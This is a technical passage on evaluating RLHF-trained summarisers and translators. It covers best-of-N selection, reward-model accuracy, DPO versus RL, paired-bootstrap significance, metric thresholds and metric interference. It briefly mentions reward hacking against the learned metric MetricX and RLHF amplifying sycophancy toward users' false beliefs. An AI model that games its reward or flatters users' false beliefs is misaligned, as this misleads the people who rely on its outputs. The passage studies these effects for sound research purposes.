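Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020, with models that are small by current standards. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from their 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and selected among them by ROUGE or by one of three learned reward models. Human labellers then compared the selected summaries with the reference summaries. ROUGE agreed with labellers only a little more often than chance. When it was used for selection, quality peaked with fewer samples than with any of the reward models, the peak was substantially lower, and quality then fell much faster.

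The decline can begin at a much smaller N. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 32 responses per prompt on tasks with checkable answers and plotted how often each reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On a set of programming tasks, many reward models picked a correct response less often from large sets than from small ones.

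A team can draw the same curve from one batch of 32 summaries per article by having the reward model pick the best summary from random subsets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Something other than the reward model has to judge the selected summaries. If their quality peaks at N = 8, the team should expect too much RL against the reward model to lower quality as well, and should use a stronger KL penalty or stop training early.

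### Selection and training with the same verifier

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, used the same learned metrics as a reward during training and to select outputs afterwards. One was COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. They fine-tuned a T5 model for English–German translation, then either trained it further with PPO or used COMET-QE to pick the best of 100 candidates per sentence. BLEURT, in the table below, is another metric trained on human ratings.

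| System | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.45 |
| RL | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 35.96 |
| Selection | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.46 |
| RL, then selection | 53.2 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 32.73 |

Selection raised COMET-QE by 11.8 points and RL raised it by 2.7. BLEURT stayed flat with both, and selection lowered BLEU by 4 points. For English–French, selection also lowered BLEURT, from 68.1 to 66.2, while RL left it unchanged. Ramos and colleagues suspect that selection overfits to the metric.

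That is plausible, but selection raised COMET-QE more than RL did. A fairer test would use a smaller N, so that both methods raise it by the same amount. Ramos and colleagues also collected no human ratings, and BLEU can fall when translations are good but worded differently from the reference.

With COMET as the scorer, RL training took 288 minutes, and the trained model then translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. Best-of-N selection needed no training but took 183 minutes for the same sentences, so RL takes less total time after about 4,900 sentences. For a summariser in daily use, best-of-N is therefore more likely to serve as a test of the verifier than as the final product.

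If selecting outputs with the reward model helps readers but RL does not, the reward model's scores are sound and the problem is probably in the training, such as a high KL penalty or too many tied scores. If RL helps but selection does not, the gain may have come from a side effect of RL, which makes the shuffled-reward run much more important.

### When a verifier holds information the generator lacks

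Even if a summariser can already tell good summaries from bad ones, a separate verifier may help because it sometimes has more information. A program that runs code or compares an answer with the known solution uses facts that the language model did not have when it wrote its output. A reward model also learns from human preferences that SFT never used.

This second advantage disappears if the policy learns from the preferences directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by taking the Bradley–Terry loss and replacing the reward with the policy's own log-probability ratio. With the scaling factor set to 1, the loss is

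$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Training makes the preferred text $y_c$ more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected text $y_r$. It involves no reward model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RL on a learned reward model and DPO on the same preferences lead to the same policies under ideal conditions, where reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring functions and training always finds the exact optimum. The reward model adds nothing in that case because passing the data through it can only lose information, and sampling from the policy cannot create any.

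The paper's experiments came out differently. The researchers used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization task. Offline DPO used the human preference pairs directly. For online DPO, the researchers trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and applied the DPO loss to the top and bottom ones. Online DPO is therefore close to using best-of-25 selection to create training data. The figures are the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the human reference.

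| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

On the smaller model, the online runs beat one pass of offline DPO by 6.4 and 9.6 points. The larger figure overstates the reward model's contribution because that run had twice as much training. Its lead over two passes of offline DPO is 7.1 points. On the larger model, the online runs gained 5.9 and 4.5 points. The best 1.4B policy is 33 points better than SFT, but offline DPO, which uses no reward model, accounts for 26 of those points.

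The paper's explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of preferences may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. On this account, the reward model contains no facts that the preference data lacked, but it generalises better from that data than a writer trained on it directly.

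A best-of-N experiment in the paper supports this. A reward model much smaller than the summariser selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should also vanish when checking is no easier than writing, and the paper reports two such cases. For two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%. The other case replaced human preferences with rankings by ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. Predicting that score well requires knowing the hidden reference summary, and a model that knew the reference could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

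These results fit the hypothesis but do not rule out others. Two-word summaries differ from full ones in many ways besides how hard they are to check, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences, references and verdicts for that task. No humans judged any of the trained policies. Still, the results suggest that a reward model helps more with paragraphs than with headlines, and that offline DPO is an alternative to consider when a team already has preference pairs.

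### Whether a verifier's accuracy predicts the trained policy

Reward models usually come with an accuracy figure, the share of held-out pairs they rank as people did. If this figure predicted the quality of the policy after training, researchers could save a lot of compute.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better language model. The researchers used PPO to train T5 models to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They took these reward models from different points in training, so their accuracy varied. The relevance models, for example, ranged from 49% to 69%. On all three criteria, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

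The evidence for this is weak because other reward models, not people, judged the answers. Those reward models had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the most accurate ones under test. Picking the best policy from a large grid of runs also favours the middle of the range if most of the runs lie there.

A sounder reason to expect accuracy to fall short is a proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the initial policy's outputs, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly under policy-gradient training, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy depends only on which text scores higher, so dividing every score by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the training signal much weaker. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for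 another. GRPO removes part of this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking and cannot detect the problem, so the team should check the spread of scores separately.

The most direct test used people as judges. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues had nine reward models each choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. They calculated a score for each copy from 12,190 votes.

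| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Accuracy on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% |
| *None (the untouched model)* | *1178* | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% |
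| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% |

Four of the nine reward models left the policy no better. The best one improved it by only 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means users would prefer the trained model about 55% of the time. The starting model had already been through several rounds of tuning, so it had less room to improve than a fresh SFT model.

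Of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the Arena scores best. The correlation was 0.80 when they gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst, possibly because a policy in training can exploit any weak area. But with nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of several correlations.

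Among these models, scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used test of reward models, correlated negatively with the outcome. Measures from best-of-N curves on tasks with checkable answers predicted the outcome less well than accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that these curves may matter more for RL methods that are more prone to over-optimisation than DPO.

The accuracy figures also need a baseline. Always choosing the longer response agrees with users on 59.8% of the hard prompts, more often than three of the nine reward models do. On tasks with checkable answers, the same rule is right 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

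The study with human votes deserves more weight than the one without. Accuracy is a reasonable way to discard poor reward models if the team measures it on pairs of its own summariser's outputs and checks the worst category as well as the average. But it is too coarse for choosing between two reward models whose accuracies differ by only a point or two.

### What training changes beyond selection

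If RL only made the base model produce its better outputs more often, best-of-N with a good verifier would achieve the same result. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give figures for mathematics, where a program checks the answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and tested it on 120 AIME competition problems.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
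|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: solved at least once | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL policy: solved at least once | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |

The share of problems solved at least once in N attempts is what best-of-N would achieve with a perfect verifier. The base model with four attempts does slightly better than the RL policy with one, so training helped about as much here as perfect selection from four samples would. Its advantage disappeared at 256 samples. However, the trained policy needs only one sample and no verifier when it is used.

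Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain. They ran the base model and the RL policy side by side on the same growing text. Where the two had the same most likely next token, they sampled from the base model, and where the two differed, they used the RL policy's choice. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions. In the main run, this mixture solved 18.4% of the problems per attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL policy. It recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

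Some of the gain came simply from the first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL policy usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. But fixed rules that inserted "Wait", another of the policy's habits, cut the score to 4.5%. When the base model began with "Alright" and then used its own top token at the points of disagreement, it scored 14.7%, so most of the gain after the opening depended on which token the RL policy chose.

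Sharpening the base model's distribution did not reproduce the gain either. It recovered 18% to 27% of the improvement on an easier benchmark and did not consistently improve results on AIME. This is evidence against the idea that RL only concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely, at least in mathematics.

Changing a few tokens can change the text a lot, because each one affects everything the model writes after it. The mixture's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the RL policy did, so the policy's token choices were useful even where its own samples had become too similar.

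The 4% figure may not hold for summaries, but the measurement is easy to repeat. The team can run the SFT summariser and the RL policy over the same summaries and count the positions where their most likely next tokens differ. If there are almost none, RL barely changed the summariser's preferred wording, which is enough to explain a flat ROUGE score. If there are many, reading a few dozen in context will show how training against the reward model changed what the policy writes.

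## Judging the size of a small metric gain

Even if training changed the summariser's wording, the rise in ROUGE from 28.4 to 28.7 could be measurement noise, or it could be real but too small for any reader to notice. A statistical test can show that noise is an unlikely explanation, but only a comparison with human ratings can show whether a 0.3-point gain matters to readers.

### Sources of noise

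Chance can affect the measured gain in three ways. The test articles are a sample, and a different sample might have favoured the SFT summariser. If the team generates summaries at a temperature above zero, a second set of summaries of the same articles would score slightly differently. The random seed for the RL run determines the order of the training data and the outputs sampled during training, so another seed would have produced a different policy.

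Inconsistent scoring software can also create a gap that more data will not average out. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored the same translations with the same COMET model under two versions of its software. From the old version to the current one, the English–German score rose from 79.6 to 83.7, while the English–Chinese score fell from 91.1 to 86.2. Running COMET in 8-bit arithmetic to save time raised the English–German score by 3 points but made the metric nearly useless, cutting its agreement with human rankings of systems from 88.5% to 38.5%. The team should therefore score both models with the same software version, at 16-bit precision or higher, before running any tests.

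### The paired bootstrap

The usual test for variation between test items is the paired bootstrap. In this example, the team has only eight test articles, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Article | SFT summariser | RL policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 33.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 22.8 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 29.3 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 35.1 | 34.0 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 25.2 | +2.6 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 28.3 | −1.2 |
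| 7 | 26.4 | 27.5 | +1.1 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 29.0 | −0.5 |
| *Mean* | *28.4* | *28.7* | *+0.3* |

The team cannot collect thousands of new test sets, so it simulates them by drawing from the one it has. It picks eight articles at random, putting each one back before the next pick, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Then it averages their differences. Drawing articles 1, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8 gives an average gain of 0.86, while drawing 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 gives an average loss of 0.19.

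A computer repeats this several thousand times and sorts the results. The middle 95% of them, here from about −0.7 to +1.4, form the 95% confidence interval. About 29% of the draws show no gain. Researchers call a gain statistically significant at the 5% level when this interval excludes zero. Here zero is well inside the interval, so the gain is not significant.

The test is "paired" because each draw keeps the two scores for an article together. Some articles are much easier to summarise than others (the SFT scores range from 22.6 to 35.1), but that variation mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Resampling the two columns separately would have made the interval more than three times as wide.

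With 1,000 articles and the same spread of differences, the interval would narrow to between +0.21 and +0.39, and the gain would be significant. BLEU pools its n-gram counts over the whole test set, so the team has to recalculate it for each draw instead of averaging article scores. The method assumes that test items are independent. If the test set has ten articles about the same election, the interval will be too narrow unless the team draws them as a group.

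### What one bootstrap leaves out

Every draw reuses the scores in the table. If the team sampled each summary independently, randomness in the sampling widens the spread of the differences, so the interval reflects it indirectly. The interval does not reflect randomness in training, because every summary in the RL column came from the same policy.

Suppose the team repeats the RL run with two more seeds and tests all three policies on the same 1,000 articles.

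| Training seed | ROUGE | Gain over SFT | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7 | +0.3 | +0.21 to +0.39 |
| 2 | 28.2 | −0.2 | −0.29 to −0.11 |
| 3 | 28.5 | +0.1 | +0.01 to +0.19 |

All three results are significant, and they contradict each other. Each interval is correct for its own policy, but the team wants to evaluate the training method, so it should treat each run as a single observation. The average gain is then 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.7. The SFT summariser is one fixed model, so only the RL run needs repeating. In a comparison with another trained arm, such as the one that uses ROUGE as its reward, both arms need several seeds.

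#### Sampling at evaluation

Sampling noise is largest on small test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points when nine models were each run 20 times on mathematics benchmarks with only the evaluation seed changed. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot exceed about 9 points. In the paper's later tests, with ten runs per model, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 2 and 8 points. These are still large because the test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

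Their results for one small model and three RL-trained versions of it show how this affects a comparison.

| Model | Mean on AIME 2024 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 6.6 |

Open-RS2 leads its starting model by 2.6 points, but the standard error of that gap is 2.9 even after ten runs each. DeepScaleR leads by 8.3 points, about three times the standard error of its gap, and was the only RL version of the starting model with robust gains across the benchmarks. The Open-RS developers originally reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several of these tests.

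The paper recommends at least ten runs on small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.5. Averaging does not remove differences between computers, though. One model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8% between five computing clusters, even when the researchers averaged over seeds. Changing the evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2 to 17.7.

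Sampling noise is a much smaller problem for a summarisation team with 1,000 test articles, because random variation in individual summaries largely averages out. The team can reduce the noise further by generating several summaries per article and averaging each article's scores before running the bootstrap.

#### Training seeds

A larger test set does not reduce training noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT to teach several models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared training data and schedules by accuracy on a 1,000-question test. Then they retrained one configuration, based on a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters, changing only the seed.

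| Seed | Accuracy score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every measured effect of changing the data or the training recipe, and it overturned five conclusions already written down. Sampling at evaluation did not contribute to the range, because decoding always took the most likely next token. Most papers would have reported an error bar of ±3.4 points, which reflects only the choice of 1,000 questions. One accuracy effect held, a difference of 6.9 points estimated across 15 separately trained models.

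From the three runs they estimated a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points and calculated how many runs each arm would need to detect a true difference $\Delta$:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would have required 11 runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required 40.

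These numbers are rough. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed for the larger effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The low score also came partly from answers in the wrong form, a problem that ROUGE does not have. Other measurements varied little across the same three seeds. The typical length of the reasoning, for example, stayed between 132 and 152 words. A team therefore cannot use the figure of 7.7 points for its own metric, and has to repeat its own training to measure how much that metric varies.

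In the invented summariser runs, ROUGE has a standard deviation of about 0.25 between seeds. Detecting a true gain of 0.3 would take around 15 runs per arm when comparing two trained arms, or 8 runs when comparing one trained arm with the fixed SFT model. Few teams will do that many. A team that can do only three runs should report all three and should not describe a 0.3-point gain as established.

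### How often metrics and people prefer the same system

If the gain passes these checks, one can judge whether it matters by taking past pairs of systems that have both metric scores and human ratings, and counting how often the two rank the same system higher. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues did this at Microsoft for 3,344 pairs of translation systems in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). Paid bilingual raters had scored about 500 sentences per system from 0 to 100, comparing each translation with its source rather than with a reference translation.

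They measured agreement twice, first trusting every metric difference, however small, and then keeping only the pairs whose metric scores differed significantly under the paired bootstrap.

| Metric | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, significant pairs only | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 83.4% | 27.4% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 85.4% | 27.3% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 95.1% | 17.3% |

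chrF, the predecessor of chrF++, counts only characters. Guessing would score 50%, so BLEU alone is a weak guide. The significance test made every metric more reliable, and COMET with a test was wrong about only one pair in twenty.

The last column shows the drawback of relying on the BLEU test: human raters found a significant difference in more than a quarter of the pairs for which the test found none. A team whose BLEU score hardly moved therefore can't conclude that its reward module did nothing.

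Larger BLEU gaps could also be misleading. Raters clearly preferred one system in 1,717 of the pairs, and BLEU scored the other system higher in 203 of those. The median BLEU difference in these 203 pairs was 1.3 points, a gain that many researchers would have accepted without question.

### Thresholds for a metric difference

An average over all pairs mixes large gaps with small ones. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, separated them, using an enlarged collection of 6,530 system pairs. They sorted the pairs by the size of the metric difference. For each size, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and calculated the share in which human raters preferred the system with the higher metric score. The resulting line was jagged, so they fitted a smooth curve,

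$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}},$$

where $x$ is the metric difference, $\varphi_1$ is the highest agreement the metric can reach and $\varphi_2$ controls how fast it gets there. They then read off the difference needed for each level of agreement.

| Agreement with human ranking | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.27 | 1.06 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
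| COMET (2020 model) | 0.08 | 0.96 | 2.10 | 3.45 |
| COMET (2022 model) | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

A gain of 0.3 BLEU agrees with human judgment about as often as a coin toss would. No BLEU gain, however large, reaches 90% agreement, because the fitted curve levels off at about 88%. In the two COMET rows, a one-point gain corresponds to 65% agreement for one version and more than 90% for the other, so a paper has to name the exact COMET model it used.

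The low end of the table is less reliable than it looks because the formula sets agreement at half its maximum when the difference is zero. For BLEU that is 44%, but agreement should be 50% when two systems have the same score, so the curve underestimates agreement for very small gains. The 0.27 BLEU difference given for 50% agreement is partly a result of the choice of curve.

Agreement of 80% means that in four out of five such pairs, the system with the higher metric score also had the higher average human rating. It does not mean that 80% of readers would notice an improvement, because a small but consistent difference in average ratings can decide the ranking even if no one could see it in a single text.

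#### Where the thresholds apply

The thresholds come from one collection of translation systems, almost none of them built on large language models. When Kocmi and colleagues tried them on 1,414 pairs from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, the general pattern held, but the 2022 COMET model did better than its thresholds predicted and a reference-free model from 2021 did much worse. They present the table mainly as a way to convert between metrics. A gain of 0.56 on the 2022 COMET model is about as trustworthy as a gain of 2.34 BLEU, whatever the true percentage is on a new task.

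The relationship between the two systems matters even more. A gain of 2 BLEU matched the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. Comparing an SFT model with the policy trained from it falls under the first case.

But that 90% may be too high, because Microsoft used BLEU to choose which improved versions to send to raters, according to the 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues. Versions that people would have liked but BLEU scored lower never reached the raters, so they could not count against BLEU. In that study, BLEU's ranking matched human judgments on 99.4% of the clearly different pairs of this kind, ahead of metrics that outperformed it everywhere else. A reward module may well improve text in ways that BLEU misses, and this selection would have removed such systems.

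### Significant gains that are too small to notice

A significance test checks whether a difference is zero, and with enough data almost any difference can be statistically significant. In the summariser example, a gain of 0.3 ROUGE becomes significant at about 100 articles. With 10,000 articles, a gain of 0.03 is also significant, which is about one more matching word in every 110 summaries.

Kocmi and colleagues showed this on real translations by scoring the same pairs of systems on larger and larger test sets. The metric difference stayed roughly constant once the test set had more than about 500 segments, but the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were truly equal) kept falling. A larger test set makes the measurement of a gap more precise without making the gap more important. Kocmi and colleagues still recommend significance tests, especially for small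 differences, along with an estimate of how much the difference matters.

Translation thresholds do not apply to ROUGE on summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) provide the closest evidence in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They used two sets of news summarisers, one with 16 systems and the other with 25, and human judgements of 100 summaries per system. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the metric and the judges rank every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

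Over all pairs, τ was 0.45 for one set and 0.73 for the other, but most of that came from easy pairs that were 5 or 10 ROUGE points apart. For pairs within 0.5 points on single-word ROUGE, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers that used the same news data and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 points.

When two systems had close ROUGE scores, which one scored higher had almost nothing to do with which one people preferred. Noise in ROUGE does not explain this, because the test set had 11,490 articles and resampling it hardly changed the ranking, even for close systems.

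There is little evidence about differences this small. In the smaller set, only about 24 pairs were within 0.5 points, so a τ of 0.08 amounts to roughly 13 agreements and 11 disagreements. With 100 judged summaries per system, the human rankings were also unstable, which would pull τ towards zero even for a good metric. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the figures their best estimates. The figures are still enough to conclude that the team's 0.3-point ROUGE gain, even if more articles and more seeds confirm it, is not a good reason to think that readers will prefer the new summaries.

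### When the metric took part in training

All these figures assume that nobody optimised the systems for the metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for improving a system with a metric and then judging it by the same metric or a related one.

They tested it most thoroughly in selecting translations. A translation model generated 20 candidates per sentence, and they used a metric to pick the one most similar on average to the others, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token at each step. These results are for English–Chinese, where the effect was strongest.

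| | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered BLEU by 4.25 points. By the published thresholds, human judges should agree with a COMET gain of that size more than 90% of the time and with a BLEU loss of that size more than 85% of the time, but both can't be right here because the two scores moved in opposite directions.

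To find the cause, Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations. When they replaced the model with a much larger one, COMET and chrF usually moved in the same direction. When they used COMET to select translations instead, COMET rose by nearly 2 points on average even where chrF had not changed. Human scores of translations from a 2024 competition showed the same distortion, so chrF's failure to recognise good paraphrases does not fully explain the problem.

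Evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection is the usual precaution, but it helps less if the two metrics are related. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though by less than selecting with COMET did. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) gives an example of more careful evaluation.

That paper used one reference-free metric only for selection. It evaluated the results with five other metrics, including BLEU and chrF++, and collected human ratings for English–Japanese.

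RL is a less direct form of interference than selection, because the metric shapes the model's weights instead of determining each output. Pombal and colleagues expect milder distortion in such cases. They found this when a metric was used only to select the training data, since most metrics still showed that the model had improved. They did not test RL. *Mending the Holes* (2026) did, and gives examples of bad translations that the learned metric MetricX scores too highly and that lead to reward hacking when MetricX is the RL reward.

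The RL run by Ramos and colleagues, which used COMET-QE as its reward, gained 1.2 COMET points but only 0.5 BLEU. If the thresholds applied, people would almost always confirm the COMET gain as an improvement, but they would confirm the BLEU gain barely more often than chance. COMET is the metric most closely related to the reward, so its gain should carry the least weight.

A lead on several automatic metrics at once can mislead, as a large public test of translation systems showed in 2025. In August, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results in November. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first on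 the metrics in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. It was still a good system, and the strongest in the category with restricted resources. These results don't prove that using metrics to choose translations caused the difference between the two rankings.

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction. They take translations from models that never used the metric in question and train a predictor to estimate that metric's score from the scores of many other metrics. They then replace the affected model's actual score on that metric with the predicted one. On data from the 2024 competition, the corrected scores ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction needs no new human ratings, but it can't remove a bias that all the other metrics share.

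The summarisation team trained its reward model on human preferences, not ROUGE scores, so ROUGE is a weak but fairly independent check on the policy trained against that model.

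## Why metrics and readers can disagree

Training a policy to raise one score also changes other properties of the text that vary with that score, such as its length or wording. Both ROUGE and readers' opinions can shift as a result, sometimes by very different amounts.

### How far training moves a metric

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. If a policy could assign any probabilities at all, the best one would be

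$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The proof in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sets the derivative of this objective to zero. Training multiplies the probability of each text by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, if one summary scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7.

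Let $g(x,y)$ be any property of a text that can be expressed as a number. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Because $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

Now measure $r$ from its average for the prompt, which leaves the policy unchanged. If $r/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is about $1 + r/\beta$ and $Z$ is about 1. The constant has no covariance with anything, so

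$$\text{change in } g \;\approx\; \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)}{\beta} \;=\; \frac{\rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_r}{\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $g$ and the reward, and the two σ's are their standard deviations.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this result to explain why training on human preferences can make a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses the same kind of covariance to calculate how much true quality improves under an imperfect reward.

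Suppose the SFT model's summaries of one article have standard deviations of 6 points in ROUGE, 0.8 points in readers' ratings on a 7-point scale, and 0.5 in reward. If β is also 0.5, then $\sigma_r/\beta$ is 1. The table compares two possible reward models.

| | Correlation with ROUGE | Correlation with ratings | Change in ROUGE | Change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.3 | +0.32 |
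| Reward model B | 0.40 | 0.05 | +2.4 | +0.04 |

A ratio of 1 is not small, but the formula is exact at any β if the three quantities follow a joint normal distribution. Reward model A produces the 0.3-point ROUGE gain the team saw and an improvement a careful rating study could detect. Reward model B would produce a ROUGE gain eight times as large, but readers would be unlikely to notice any difference.

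ROUGE correlates with quality, but it need not rise when quality does. Two measures can each correlate with quality without correlating with each other. If ROUGE correlates 0.3 with quality and the reward correlates 0.4 with quality, the correlation between the reward and ROUGE can be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.99. An improvement in quality would guarantee a rise in ROUGE only if the two correlated above about 0.92.

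#### Predicting the change before training

Training usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum that β allows, so the measured KL divergence is a better guide than β. Under the normal model, the divergence equals $(\sigma_r/\beta)^2/2$, which gives

$$\text{change in } g \approx \rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The formula for best-of-N had the same form, with the expected maximum $m_N$ in place of the square root. The example above corresponds to a divergence of 0.5 nats.

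The team can use the 16 summaries per article from its selection test to calculate the correlation between reward and ROUGE within each article. If the formula predicts a ROUGE gain of about 0.3, an observed gain of 0.3 is no reason to doubt the reward model. The prediction is rough because real training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward.

#### Properties that are present or absent

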